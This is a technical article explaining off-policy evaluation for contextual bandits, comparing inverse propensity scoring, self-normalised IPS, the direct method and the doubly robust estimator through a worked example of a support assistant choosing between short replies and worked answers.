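# Doubly robust off-policy evaluation: estimating a new AI policy's value from logged interactions, and when the estimate is efficient

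## Estimating a new policy's value from another policy's log

Off-policy evaluation uses records collected under one decision rule to estimate how well a new rule would perform. Such rules might pick articles for a news page, advertisements for a search engine, treatments for patients, or the style of an AI assistant's replies. The doubly robust estimator, one of the main tools, combines a model that predicts rewards with weights that correct for how often the old rule took each action. Statisticians developed the idea for incomplete data from the 1970s onwards, and Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, applied it to logs of automated decisions.

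The alternative to using a log is to try the new rule on live users. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters et al., 2012), which studied ad placement on the Bing search engine, found such experiments expensive and slow because each needs a complete implementation of the change and typically a couple of months of traffic. A live trial also exposes users to an untested rule (Wang, Agarwal and Dudík, 2017, *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*). A single log can be used to evaluate many candidate rules. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird et al., 2016) cites a figure of one billion candidates evaluated with the data needed for 21 live A/B tests, in which each variant serves its own random slice of users.

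### The setting and a running example

The usual model is the contextual bandit, named after a slot machine whose player sees only the payout of the lever they pull. In each interaction, a system observes a context x, takes an action a, and receives a numerical reward r for that action only. On a news page, the context might be the reader's location and browsing history, and the action might be the article shown in the top slot, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

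A policy is a rule that gives each context a probability distribution over actions. The logging policy, π0, chose the actions in the recorded data, and the target policy, π, is the one whose value somebody wants to know. The propensity π0(a|x) is the probability with which the logging policy chose action a in context x. The reward function q(x,a) is the true mean reward that action a would bring in context x. The policy value is then

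V = E[Σ_a π(a|x) q(x,a)]

where the expectation runs over contexts. For each context, take the mean reward of every action in the proportions in which the target policy would use it, then average over contexts.

The log holds n triples of context, action and reward, with only one reward in each triple. Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe this in terms of potential outcomes in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*. Each interaction has a potential reward R(a) for every available action a, but R(a) is observed only for the action taken. If a reader clicks on a sports article, we can't tell from that click whether the same reader would have clicked on politics. In image classification, by contrast, anyone who knows the correct label of a photograph can score any prediction about it.

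Suppose an assistant handles support requests and can send either a short reply or a worked answer. The reward is 1 if the response resolves the request. The logging policy sends worked answers mostly for easy requests, and the target policy would always send one.

| Request | Share of requests | Propensity of a worked answer | Worked answers that resolve the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 50% | 80% |
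| Hard | 50% | 10% | 60% |

The target policy's value is V = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70. The success rate of short replies does not affect V because the target policy never sends them.

### Why averaging the matching interactions misleads

Averaging the rewards from only those interactions where the logging policy did what the target policy would have done can give a biased estimate. In this example, those interactions are the logged worked answers. Out of 1,000 requests, the 500 easy ones yield 250 worked answers, of which 200 succeed, and the 500 hard ones yield 50, of which 30 succeed. The average is 230/300, or 0.767, compared with a true value of 0.70. It is too high because easy requests succeed more often and make up five-sixths of the worked answers but only half of the traffic.

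The same thing happens in medicine, where it can reverse a ranking. Bottou and colleagues retell a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments, each given to 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large stones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive procedure to most of the patients with small stones, who were easier to treat. If stone size was the only thing that distorted the comparison, giving one treatment to all 700 patients would have produced success rates of about 83% for surgery and 78% for the less invasive procedure.

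Bottou and colleagues found a reversal in the Bing data that is harder to explain. Users clicked on the second advertisement on 7.5% of pages where the system had predicted many clicks for the top one, and on 6.2% of the other pages. When the pages were split by the second advertisement's predicted click rate, the difference reversed in both halves. The cause was probably the user's intention, since people who are shopping click more on everything, but Bottou and colleagues warn that another unknown factor could reverse the conclusion again.

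Matching works when the logging policy ignores the context. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) proved that it gives an unbiased estimate when the logging policy picks uniformly at random among K actions. Each interaction is then kept with probability 1/K whatever its context, so the kept interactions have the same mix of contexts as the traffic. For other randomised logs, they suggest rejection sampling, which discards further records so that the mix of contexts matches the traffic. In the assistant's log, that would mean keeping one in five of the easy worked answers and all of the hard ones. The average would then tend to 0.70, but it would use only a tenth of the log.

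### Bias, variance and standard error

An estimator computes an estimate of V from a log, and another log of the same length would give a slightly different estimate. Bias is the average estimate over all the logs that could have arisen, minus the true V. Variance is the average squared difference between the estimates and their own average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the reward. The mean squared error, the usual single measure of accuracy, is the squared bias plus the variance.

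The plain average over worked answers has a bias of about 0.067. In a log of 10,000 requests, it uses about 3,000 worked answers, so its standard error is about 0.008 and its 95% interval, roughly 0.75 to 0.78, misses the true value. With a million requests, the standard error falls to 0.0008 but the bias does not change, so the interval narrows around the wrong value. A live trial of the target policy on 10,000 requests would have no bias and a standard error of 0.0046, which is a useful benchmark for estimates computed from a log.

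Standard errors usually shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so an extra decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as much data. An estimator V̂ has root-n normality if √n(V̂ − V) approaches a normal distribution centred on zero as n grows. This typically happens when the estimator's error behaves like an average of n independent terms. The estimator's variance is then the variance of one term divided by n, as *Robust variance estimation and inference for causal effect estimation* (2018) sets out, and an analyst can estimate it from the log. The interval V̂ ± 1.96 standard errors then covers V in about 95% of large logs.

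"Centred on zero" requires the bias to vanish faster than 1/√n. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) imposes conditions on its fitted models for this reason. The plain average falls far short of this requirement, since its bias multiplied by √n grows from 6.7 at 10,000 requests to 67 at a million.

### The assumptions that make the value recoverable

Given enough records, the log can supply E[r | x, a], the mean reward among interactions where the context was x and the logging policy chose a. Computing V requires q(x,a) = E[R(a) | x], the mean reward if every interaction with context x had received a. If the two are equal wherever the target policy might act, replacing q(x,a) with E[r | x, a] in the formula for V gives the right answer. In the example, this means taking 0.80 and 0.60 separately from the log and weighting them by the true shares of easy and hard requests. Several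 conditions must hold for the substitution to be valid and for the result to describe the policy once it is running.

The recorded context must include everything that affected both the action and the reward. A common cause missing from the record is an unobserved confounder. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows how easily one arises when users choose their own language model. A reader who likes concise summaries picks a model known for them and then rates its output generously. In coding, the difficulty of a repository may affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether the resulting patch works. The paper's remedy takes causal information from a small randomised experiment and a simulator that reruns the models, and uses the large log only to reduce estimation error.

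If the assistant's log recorded only actions and rewards, and not difficulty, it would look the same as the log of a different assistant that sends worked answers to a random 30% of requests and resolves 76.7% of those requests regardless of difficulty. The target policy's value is 0.70 for the first assistant and 0.767 for the second, and no method could tell the two cases apart from such a log, however long.

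Overlap requires the logging policy to have some chance of taking every action the target policy might take, so π0(a|x) > 0 wherever π(a|x) > 0. If the assistant had never sent a worked answer to a hard request, the log would be compatible with any success rate on hard requests from 0 to 100%, and hence with any V from 0.40 to 0.90. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call these gaps blind spots and show that a standard weighting estimator in effect counts the missing rewards as zero. In this example, the estimate would settle at 0.40 however much data arrived. The problem is common with large catalogues, since a recommender may never show most of its films or songs to most people. Propensities that are tiny but above zero satisfy the condition but can still make estimates noisy. Analysts can reduce the noise by capping weights or extrapolating,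 though both can add bias.

Interactions must also be independent, which is usually formalized by treating each triple of context, action and reward as a separate draw, as in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020). Marketplaces and social networks routinely violate this assumption. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes spillovers between connected people from spillovers between competitors, and gives the example of LinkedIn, where feedback from viewers changes what creators do. The assistant could have a similar problem if worked answers took so much computing time that giving one for every request, instead of for 30% of them, slowed the whole service. An action can also change later contexts. *The Replay Gap* (2026) describes how switching models partway through an AI agent's task leads the agent into situations that the old log does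 not contain.

Finally, the contexts and rewards must stay as they were when the log was collected. Otherwise the estimate can still be correct for the past, but it is a poor forecast. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of music streaming, where listeners want different things on weekdays and at weekends. If hard requests grew from half of the assistant's traffic to 80%, the target policy's value would drop from 0.70 to 0.64, even if it handled each kind of request as well as before. On Microsoft's MSN home page, Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day's data and did not update it. Its click rate was 73% of a freshly trained policy's on the second day and 46% on the third.

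Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. Recorded propensities show where overlap is thin, and comparing one month with the next gives some warning of drift, but the log doesn't reveal confounding in this way. Randomisation is the dependable protection against confounding. If the system draws actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on recorded information, no hidden cause can affect both the action and the reward.

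### What a system has to record

For each interaction, the log needs the context, the action, the reward and the propensity of the action taken. Agarwal and colleagues insist that the system record the context, action and propensity at the moment of decision and add the reward when it arrives. Rewards that arrive faster for some actions than for others can also cause bias, so their system waits a fixed time for every reward and records a default, such as zero, if none has arrived.

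The log can be wrong in several ways. MSN's editors sometimes overrode the algorithm by locking an article in place, and a typical system would record the editors' choice with the probability of the algorithm's choice. Users' browsing histories also changed between the decision and the later training run. To measure the effect of such faults, the team introduced them into MSN data and compared a policy's apparent performance on the faulty log with its performance on held-out data. With correct logs, the two agreed to within 5%. Overriding 10% of the actions without correcting the probabilities made them differ by a factor of 3.0. Letting the identity of the chosen action leak into the context made them differ by a factor of 8.7, and stale browsing histories in 20% of records by a factor of only 1.2.

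The propensity is the field that systems most often lack, yet it can make up for other missing information. If the assistant's engineers lost the difficulty labels but kept the propensities, they could still recover the value of 0.70, because every worked answer marked 0.5 would have gone to an easy request and every one marked 0.1 to a hard one. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) reports that large advertising systems typically neither log propensities nor have well-defined ones, because auctions, caching and business rules alter the choice after the ranking model has made it.

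An analyst without recorded propensities can try to estimate them from the log. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) showed that this can work even when the logging policy involved no randomness. For example, a site that always shows advertisement A on Monday and B on Tuesday can be treated as if it chose each with probability one half, provided that both days bring equal numbers of visitors from the same population. If Tuesday's visitors differ from Monday's, a difference in results between the advertisements may be partly due to the visitors. Estimated propensities also contain error, which passes into any estimate of V that relies on them.

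## Inverse propensity scoring and the direct method

Easy requests are over-represented among the assistant's logged worked answers, so the plain average is 0.767 instead of 0.70. Two standard methods correct this bias. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) reweights the logged rewards so that easy and hard requests count in their true proportions. The direct method fits a model of the reward function and averages its predictions for the actions the target policy would take. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) compared the two for contextual bandits in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*. IPS needs an accurate description of the logging policy, which the system's operator often has, while the direct method needs an accurate model of the rewards, which is usually harder to get.

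### Weighting the logged rewards

For each logged interaction, IPS divides the target policy's probability of the logged action by its propensity. It multiplies the reward by this importance weight and averages the products over the whole log:

V̂_IPS = (1/n) Σ_i w(x_i, a_i) r_i, with w(x,a) = π(a|x)/π0(a|x)

The average runs over all n interactions, including those with weight zero. In the assistant's log, short replies have weight 0 because the target policy never sends them. A worked answer has weight 1/0.5 = 2 if the request was easy and 1/0.1 = 10 if it was hard. Out of 1,000 requests, the 200 successful worked answers to easy requests contribute 400 and the 30 to hard requests contribute 300, so the estimate is 700/1,000 = 0.70.

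IPS is unbiased if the propensities are correct and overlap holds. In any context x,

E[w(x,a) r | x] = Σ_a π0(a|x) · [π(a|x)/π0(a|x)] · q(x,a) = Σ_a π(a|x) q(x,a)

and averaging over contexts gives V. The propensities cancel, and nothing in the argument depends on the shape of q.

Inverse propensity scoring comes from survey sampling. In *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, Horvitz and Thompson (1952) estimated a population total from samples whose members had unequal chances of selection. They divided each observed value by that member's probability of being in the sample, so a household with a 1 in 100 chance of selection stands for 100 households. When everyone has the same chance, the formula reduces to the sample mean times the population size, as the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* notes. For the assistant, the population is the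 set of logged requests, and the value for each request is the reward a worked answer would have brought. The sample is the set of requests that got a worked answer under the logging policy.

### How noisy the weighted average is

Each term w·r has mean V, so its variance is E[w²r²] − V², and the variance of IPS is this divided by n. In the example, E[w²r²] is 0.5 × 0.80/0.5 + 0.5 × 0.60/0.1 = 3.80. Subtracting V² = 0.49 gives a variance of 3.31 per observation.

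With 10,000 logged requests, the standard error is therefore 0.018, compared with 0.0046 for a live trial of the same size. Matching the live trial's precision would take about 158,000 logged requests. Most of the noise comes from successful worked answers to hard requests, which are 3% of the records but contribute 3.0 of the 3.8 in E[w²r²].

Dudík and colleagues split the variance by origin. For a target policy that always takes one action per context, and with correct propensities, it equals

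Var[q] + E[Var(r | x,a)/π0] + E[q² (1 − π0)/π0]

with everything evaluated at the target policy's action. In the example, the difference between easy and hard requests contributes 0.01, and the uncertainty about whether a given answer will succeed contributes 1.36. The remaining 1.94 comes from chance in which requests received a worked answer. It would remain even if every outcome were certain, since a request that got a short reply still enters the average as zero.

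Small propensities make IPS estimates imprecise. Agarwal and colleagues give an error bound that holds for many candidate policies at once. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, but it is also proportional to 1/√(εn), where ε is the smallest propensity in the log. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that the variance can be infinite if the weights have no upper limit. Capping the weights prevents this but introduces some bias.

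### What a wrongly recorded propensity does

Suppose that the system records p̂(a|x) when the true propensity is π0(a|x). The cancellation in the proof is then incomplete, and the bias of IPS is

−E[Σ_a π(a|x) q(x,a) (1 − π0(a|x)/p̂(a|x))]

If the assistant's log records a propensity of 0.2 for worked answers to hard requests when the true propensity was 0.1, those answers get a weight of 5 instead of 10. Hard requests then contribute 0.15 to the estimate instead of 0.30, so the IPS estimate converges to 0.55, a bias of −0.15. The standard error does not reveal the bias, since at 10,000 requests it is 0.011 rather than the 0.018 it would be with the correct, larger weights. The 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.57.

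The same error matters less where propensities are large. Recording 0.6 instead of 0.5 for easy requests is also an error of 0.1, but it causes a bias of only −0.067. Recording a propensity that is too low can be worse. A recorded value of 0.05 for hard requests would double their weight and raise the estimate to 1.00, a perfect success rate.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, ran into this problem when they evaluated a search engine's spelling corrector from logs. They rank verifying propensities among the most critical steps. One safeguard is to store the random seed for every choice, so that an engineer can rerun the draw and see whether it yields the logged action. An easier check is to compare how often an action occurs with the frequency expected from its recorded propensities. In the faulty assistant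 log, the expected count is 3,500 worked answers in 10,000 requests, but the log contains about 3,000.

The mean weight provides another check. With correct propensities, the expected weight is 1 for any target policy, as *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) notes in its sanity checks for advertising data. In the faulty log, the mean weight is 0.75, which is about 19 standard errors below 1 with 10,000 interactions. But errors in the propensities can cancel. If the log also gave the propensity for easy requests as 1/3 instead of 1/2, the mean weight would return to 1 and the estimate would be 0.75, still wrong by 0.05. Computing the mean weight separately for easy and hard requests would reveal the errors, since it should be 1 in every context.

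### Self-normalised IPS

IPS can return impossible values. If a log of ten requests has just two worked answers, one to an easy request and one to a hard request, and both are successful, IPS estimates a success rate of (2 + 10)/10 = 1.2, or 120%. The estimate is too high only because the weights happen to average 1.2 instead of 1.

Self-normalised IPS divides by the sum of the weights that actually occurred, instead of by n:

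V̂_SNIPS = Σ_i w_i r_i / Σ_i w_i

For the log of ten requests, the self-normalized estimate is 12/12 = 1. It is a weighted average of observed rewards, so it always lies within their range. In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims show why this matters when a search over many policies relies on the estimate. In their example, restated here in terms of rewards, the logging policy picks uniformly among k actions. In each context, one action is right and has a reward of 2, and the others have a reward of 1. If no context repeats in the log, a policy that copies the logged actions gets an IPS estimate of at least k, although no policy's true value exceeds 2. With 100 actions, the search would pick that policy over the best one because its IPS estimate would be at least 100.

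Self-normalising also removes the dependence of IPS's variance on the arbitrary zero point of the reward scale. Scoring the assistant's failures as 0 and its successes as 1 gives IPS a variance of 3.31. Scores of −1 and 0 carry the same information but lower the variance to 2.11, while scores of 1 and 2 raise it to 14.51. Adding a constant to every reward shifts the self-normalised estimate by exactly that constant and leaves its variance unchanged.

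The variance follows from writing the error as

V̂_SNIPS − V = [(1/n) Σ_i w_i (r_i − V)] / [(1/n) Σ_i w_i]

In a large log the denominator is close to 1, and the numerator is an average of independent terms with mean zero. The variance per observation is therefore approximately E[w²(r − V)²], the formula Owen gives. In the example, easy requests contribute 0.17 and hard requests 1.25, for a total of 1.42. The standard error at 10,000 requests is 0.012, and plain IPS would require 2.3 times as much data to reach it.

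Self-normalization introduces a small bias, because the expectation of a ratio is not the ratio of the expectations. To leading order, the bias is −E[w²(r − V)]/n, or 0.4/n in the example. At 10,000 requests that is 0.00004, about 1/300 of the standard error. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) found in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* that the bias disappears when the two policies are the same, and that their bound on it loosens as the policies differ more.

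Self-normalising IPS can reduce variance by much more than it increases squared bias. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports that, in a test on rankings of 14 items, self-normalising a ranking version of IPS cut its variance from 313.7 to 6.5 and raised its squared bias from 1.0 to 4.0. Self-normalisation needs no tuning, and *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024) describes it as a common first choice in practice.

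Self-normalising does not always help, though. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023) includes simulations in which it barely changed or slightly increased the mean squared error. It could also increase the variance in the assistant example. If worked answers resolved only 10% of hard requests instead of 60%, plain IPS would have a variance of 1.10 and self-normalised IPS 1.35. Most of the large weights would then fall on rewards of zero, which add no noise to plain IPS. Self-normalising subtracts V from those rewards, so the large weights multiply −0.45 instead of 0.

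Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, explain both outcomes by comparing self-normalised IPS with a version of IPS that subtracts a constant baseline β:

V̂_β = β + (1/n) Σ_i w_i (r_i − β)

This estimator is unbiased for any β fixed in advance. Plain IPS is the case β = 0, and in large logs self-normalised IPS behaves like the case β = V. The variance is lowest at β = Cov(w, wr)/Var(w), which generally differs from both. For the assistant this is 3.1/5 = 0.62, nearer to the success rate on hard requests because they have the large weights. The resulting variance is 1.39, slightly below 1.42. The improvement is larger when the policies differ more, and Jeunen and Gupta recommend the optimal baseline once a modest amount of data is available. Estimating β from the same log introduces a bias of order 1/n, as self-normalising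 does.

### Predicting the rewards instead

The direct method starts by fitting a reward model q̂(x,a) to the logged triples. The analyst then uses the model to predict the reward of each action the target policy might take in each logged context, and averages the predictions:

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a π(a|x_i) q̂(x_i, a)

The direct method uses every logged context, whichever action the logging policy took. Its formula contains no propensities, which is why Malmir and colleagues chose it for advertising systems.

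If the assistant's reward model estimates separate success rates for easy and hard requests, it will predict about 0.80 and 0.60, and the direct method will give about 0.70. A model that ignores context will predict the overall success rate of the logged worked answers, 0.767, for every request, so the direct method will reproduce the plain average and its bias of +0.067.

The bias of the direct method is the reward model's average error over the target policy's actions, E[Σ_a π(a|x)(q̂(x,a) − q(x,a))]. But fitting the model makes its errors small over the logging policy's actions. The model that ignores context is 0.033 too low on easy requests and 0.167 too high on hard ones. These errors average exactly zero over the logged worked answers, because five-sixths of those went to easy requests. Under the target policy, half of the worked answers would go to hard requests, so the errors would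 average +0.067.

Testing the model on held-out records from the same log would barely reveal the problem. Its mean squared prediction error on worked answers is 0.179, compared with 0.173 for a model with both success rates exactly right. Someone comparing models by this measure could easily mistake the difference for noise, especially if the log has few hard worked answers. Adding difficulty to the model removes the bias in this example, but real contexts have many features. Where the logging policy seldom chose an action, a flexible model has little data to fit, and a rigid one extrapolates from the cases most common in the log.

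A flawed model can also fail when the logging policy chooses every action equally often. Dudík, Langford and Li ran experiments on nine public classification datasets. They treated each predicted label as an action and revealed the outcome of only one label, chosen uniformly at random. The direct method's linear model fit the evaluated classifier's errors poorly, and its estimates were much more biased than those of IPS.

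A bias shared equally by all candidate policies doesn't change their ranking. But Malmir and colleagues point out that the bias usually depends on which actions a policy favours, so a worse policy can rank first. For example, the model that ignores context scores the assistant's target policy at 0.767. If it correctly predicted a rival policy's true value of 0.75, it would rank the rival below the target policy.

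### Why the standard error misses the bias

A misspecified reward model makes nearly the same error in every log, so the standard error, which reflects only variation between logs, does not include it. For a reward model fitted on separate data, Dudík and colleagues give the variance of the direct method as the variance of the predictions across contexts, divided by n. The model that ignores context makes the same prediction for every request, so this formula gives a standard error of zero even though the estimate is wrong by 0.067.

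The formula also leaves out the noise in fitting the model, because it treats the fitted model as fixed. For the model with separate rates for easy and hard requests, the spread of the predictions implies a standard error of 0.001 at 10,000 requests. The true standard error is 0.0117 if the analyst fits the model on the same log, because the success rate on hard requests is estimated from only about 500 worked answers. Refitting the model on resampled copies of the log would account for this noise, but it would not correct misspecification. The model that ignores context would then get the same interval as the plain average, and that interval does not contain 0.70.

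### What each method needs on its own

Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, compared the methods on an AI agent that chose among tools for reading documents, closing tickets and granting discounts. A simulator could run every choice, so the true values were available. The log contained exact propensities, and the reward was task success minus costs and penalties. For each condition, the table gives the mean absolute error over 35 combinations of target policy and random seed.

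| Condition | Direct method | IPS | Self-normalised IPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate observations | 0.0019 | 0.0413 | 0.0261 |
| 5% random exploration instead of 30% | 0.0517 | 0.0731 | 0.0406 |
| 600 training decisions instead of 6,000 | 0.0590 | 0.0221 | 0.0201 |
| Linear reward model | 0.1039 | 0.0404 | 0.0297 |
| Environment changed after training | 0.0772 | 0.0240 | 0.0210 |

With accurate observations and enough data, the direct method was more than ten times as accurate as self-normalised IPS. It did worse than both weighting methods when its reward model had little training data, was too simple or was out of date. IPS still worked after the environment changed because the evaluation log came from the new conditions, while the reward model still described the old ones.

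Li's original reward model predicted success and unsafe outcomes, then subtracted the tools' list prices, even though some failed calls cost nothing. Li replaced it with a model that predicted the whole realised reward. On a somewhat different set of target policies, this cut the direct method's error in the linear condition from 0.087 to 0.014. In the changed environment the error hardly moved, from 0.096 to 0.095, because a better form of model could not make up for training data from the wrong period.

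An analyst who relies on IPS alone needs correct propensities, overlap, and a log large enough that a few heavily weighted records do not dominate the estimate. Recorded propensities allow checks on all three, and if the checks pass, the standard error is a fair guide to the likely error. Self-normalised IPS has the same requirements and also needs a log large enough to make its bias negligible. Its bounded range can make bad propensities harder to notice. For example, when the hard-request propensity is incorrectly recorded as 0.2, the estimate converges to 0.733, which is plausible but wrong.

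The direct method doesn't need propensities and gives an estimate even for actions the logging policy never took. Trusting that estimate requires assuming that the reward model's errors average out over the target policy's actions. A good fit to the log is not enough evidence for this assumption. The logged rewards can test it only if the analyst weights the model's errors on hard requests by how often the target policy would encounter such requests.

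## The doubly robust estimator and its errors

The doubly robust (DR) estimator uses the logged rewards to correct the direct method. For each logged interaction, it takes the residual, which is the reward minus the reward model's prediction, and multiplies it by w. It then adds the average of these products to the direct method's estimate:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_a π(a|x_i) q̂(x_i,a) + w(x_i,a_i) (r_i − q̂(x_i,a_i)) ]

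The assistant's reward model that ignores context predicts 0.767 for every worked answer. Out of 1,000 requests, the 250 worked answers to easy requests produce 200 successes, 8.3 more than the 191.7 the model predicts. With a weight of 2, this excess contributes +16.7. The 50 worked answers to hard requests produce 30 successes, 8.3 fewer than the predicted 38.3, and with a weight of 10 this shortfall contributes −83.3. Dividing the sum of the two contributions by the 1,000 requests gives a correction of −0.067, which brings the estimate from 0.767 to the true value of 0.70.

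### Two routes to the formula

If the reward model predicts zero everywhere, the formula reduces to IPS. It also has a second form, which starts from IPS:

V̂_DR = V̂_IPS − (1/n) Σ_i [ w(x_i,a_i) q̂(x_i,a_i) − Σ_a π(a|x_i) q̂(x_i,a) ]

If the propensities are correct, the bracket has mean zero for any reward model fixed in advance, so subtracting it adds no bias. If q̂ resembles q, subtracting it also reduces noise, because the bracket is then positively correlated with the IPS error. The constant baseline β described earlier is the special case in which q̂ is the same for every context and action.

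Statisticians reached the doubly robust estimator by two routes. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) traces the first to survey sampling, where in 1976 Cassel, Särndal and Wretman added a weighted residual to a regression estimate of a population mean. Because the survey's design fixed the selection probabilities, a poor regression could not bias the result in large samples, and survey statisticians called such estimators "robust". Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994) independently took the second route to estimate regression coefficients from incomplete data. They started with inverse-probability weighting and added a term that averages zero when the probabilities are right. The estimator is called "doubly" robust because it also converges to the truth when the probabilities are wrong but the outcome model is right.

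In *Comment*, a reply to Kang and Schafer, Tan (2007) argues that the doubly robust estimator is better described as IPS with a reward model added than as the direct method with weights added. Adding a good reward model to IPS can reduce both its bias and its variance. Adding weights to the direct method removes bias if the reward model is wrong, but usually reduces precision if the model is right.

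### The bias is an average of products

Suppose that the analyst uses a propensity p̂(a|x) when the true one is π0(a|x), and that both p̂ and q̂ come from data separate from the evaluation log. (Fitting them on the same log raises further problems, which cross-fitting addresses.) In context x, the weighted residual has the mean

Σ_a π0(a|x) · [π(a|x)/p̂(a|x)] · (q(x,a) − q̂(x,a))

Adding the direct method's prediction, Σ_a π(a|x) q̂(x,a), subtracting the true value for that context and averaging over contexts gives the bias:

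Bias = E[ Σ_a π(a|x) · (1 − π0(a|x)/p̂(a|x)) · (q̂(x,a) − q(x,a)) ]

The first bracket is the relative error of the propensity, (p̂ − π0)/p̂, and the second is the error of the reward model. If either is zero, the product is zero. When the propensity is correct, the weighted residual measures the reward model's error without bias and cancels it. When the reward model is correct, the residuals are noise that averages zero within every context, so wrong weights add no bias.

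The estimator is unbiased if, for each context and action, at least one of the two models is correct, even if neither is correct everywhere. Dudík and colleagues derived the bias formula without assuming that either model was correct, whereas most earlier analyses assumed a correct model or very large samples. When both models are slightly wrong, the bias can still be small, because a 10% propensity error leaves only about a tenth of the reward model's error.

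If the assistant's log records a propensity of 0.2 instead of 0.1 for hard requests, the relative propensity error is 0.5. Hard requests are half of the traffic, and the model that ignores context is too high by 0.167 on them, so the bias is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.167 = +0.042. The table shows the value each estimate converges to, including when the system records 0.05.

| Estimator | Recorded 0.1 (correct) | Recorded 0.2 | Recorded 0.05 |
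|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method, ignoring context | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.767 |
| IPS | 0.700 | 0.550 | 1.000 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.700 | 0.733 | 0.667 |
| DR, reward model ignoring context | 0.700 | 0.742 | 0.617 |
| DR, separate rates for easy and hard | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

In the last column, the DR estimate with the poor reward model is 0.083 too low, a larger error than the direct method's 0.067. Propensities that are too high and too low have different effects. If p̂ is too high, the factor 1 − π0/p̂ lies between 0 and 1, so part of the reward model's error remains. If p̂ is less than half of π0, the factor is below −1, and the correction overshoots, leaving an error larger than the original. This error grows without limit as p̂ approaches zero. Tan gives the example of a propensity of 0.01 that an analyst estimates as 0.001. The absolute error is tiny, but the weight is ten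 times too large, so the factor is −9 and the reward model's error becomes nine times as large with the opposite sign.

Double robustness does not protect against an unobserved confounder. It also does not help where the logging policy never took the target policy's action, because there are no residuals there to correct the reward model's error.

### The three parts of the variance

With correct propensities, the variance of one term of the average splits into three parts. Fix the context and the action first. The only randomness left is in the reward, and the weight multiplies it. Then let the action vary within a context, which changes how much of the reward model's error the weighted residual picks up. Finally, let the context vary. Adding up the three gives

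n · Var(V̂_DR) = E[w² Var(r|x,a)] + E[Var(wΔ | x)] + Var(Σ_a π(a|x) q(x,a))

where Δ = q̂ − q is the reward model's error. For a target policy that takes one fixed action in each context, the first part is E[Var(r|x,a)/π0] and the second is E[Δ²(1 − π0)/π0], with everything evaluated at that action.

The first and third parts are the same as for IPS. The second replaces the term in q² that made up most of the variance of IPS, so the gain depends on whether the model's errors are smaller than the rewards. For the assistant, the two unchanged parts total 1.37. With the model that ignores context, the second part adds 0.126, almost all of it from hard requests, where the model's error is larger and (1 − π0)/π0 is 9. The total is about 1.50, compared with 3.31 for IPS. At 10,000 requests, the standard error falls from 0.018 to 0.012.

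A perfect reward model would only reduce the variance further to 1.37. It can remove the second part but not the reward noise, which the weights still magnify. (1.37 is also the lowest variance attainable here without further assumptions, the subject of the next section.)

As with IPS, a wrong propensity can make the estimate look more precise. When the propensity for hard requests is wrongly logged as 0.2, the variance of the DR estimate falls to about 0.50, and the 95% interval at 10,000 requests, roughly 0.73 to 0.76, excludes the true value.

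A bad enough reward model can make the DR estimator noisier than IPS even when the propensities are correct. Tan describes a remedy that multiplies the bracket in the second form of the estimator by a coefficient estimated from the data. A coefficient of 0 gives IPS, and 1 gives the ordinary DR estimator. In large samples with a correct propensity model, Tan's version is at least as precise as both, and it remains doubly robust. For the assistant's reward model that ignores context, the best coefficient is about 0.81, which reduces the variance from 1.50 to 1.39.

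### Fitting the reward model for this purpose

Ordinary least squares weights the errors on all logged records equally, but the variance formula gives them different weights. Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, choose the reward model that minimises the variance of the DR estimate, an idea they credit to work by Cao and colleagues on missing data. For a target policy with one fixed action per context, they fit the model by weighted least squares on the records where the logging policy took that action, with weights of (1 − π0)/π0². This weight is the product of 1/π0, which corrects for how rarely such records appear in the log, and (1 − π0)/π0, which multiplies the squared error in the variance formula.

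The assistant's worked answers get a weight of 2 for easy requests and 90 for hard ones. A model that can predict only a single number therefore predicts 0.62, close to the success rate on hard requests.

| Reward model for worked answers | Prediction | Variance from model error | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (IPS) | 0 | 1.94 | 3.31 |
| One rate, ordinary fit | 0.767 | 0.126 | 1.50 |
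| One rate, records weighted by 1/π0 | 0.70 | 0.050 | 1.42 |
| One rate, fitted to minimise variance | 0.62 | 0.018 | 1.39 |
| Separate rates | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0 | 1.37 |

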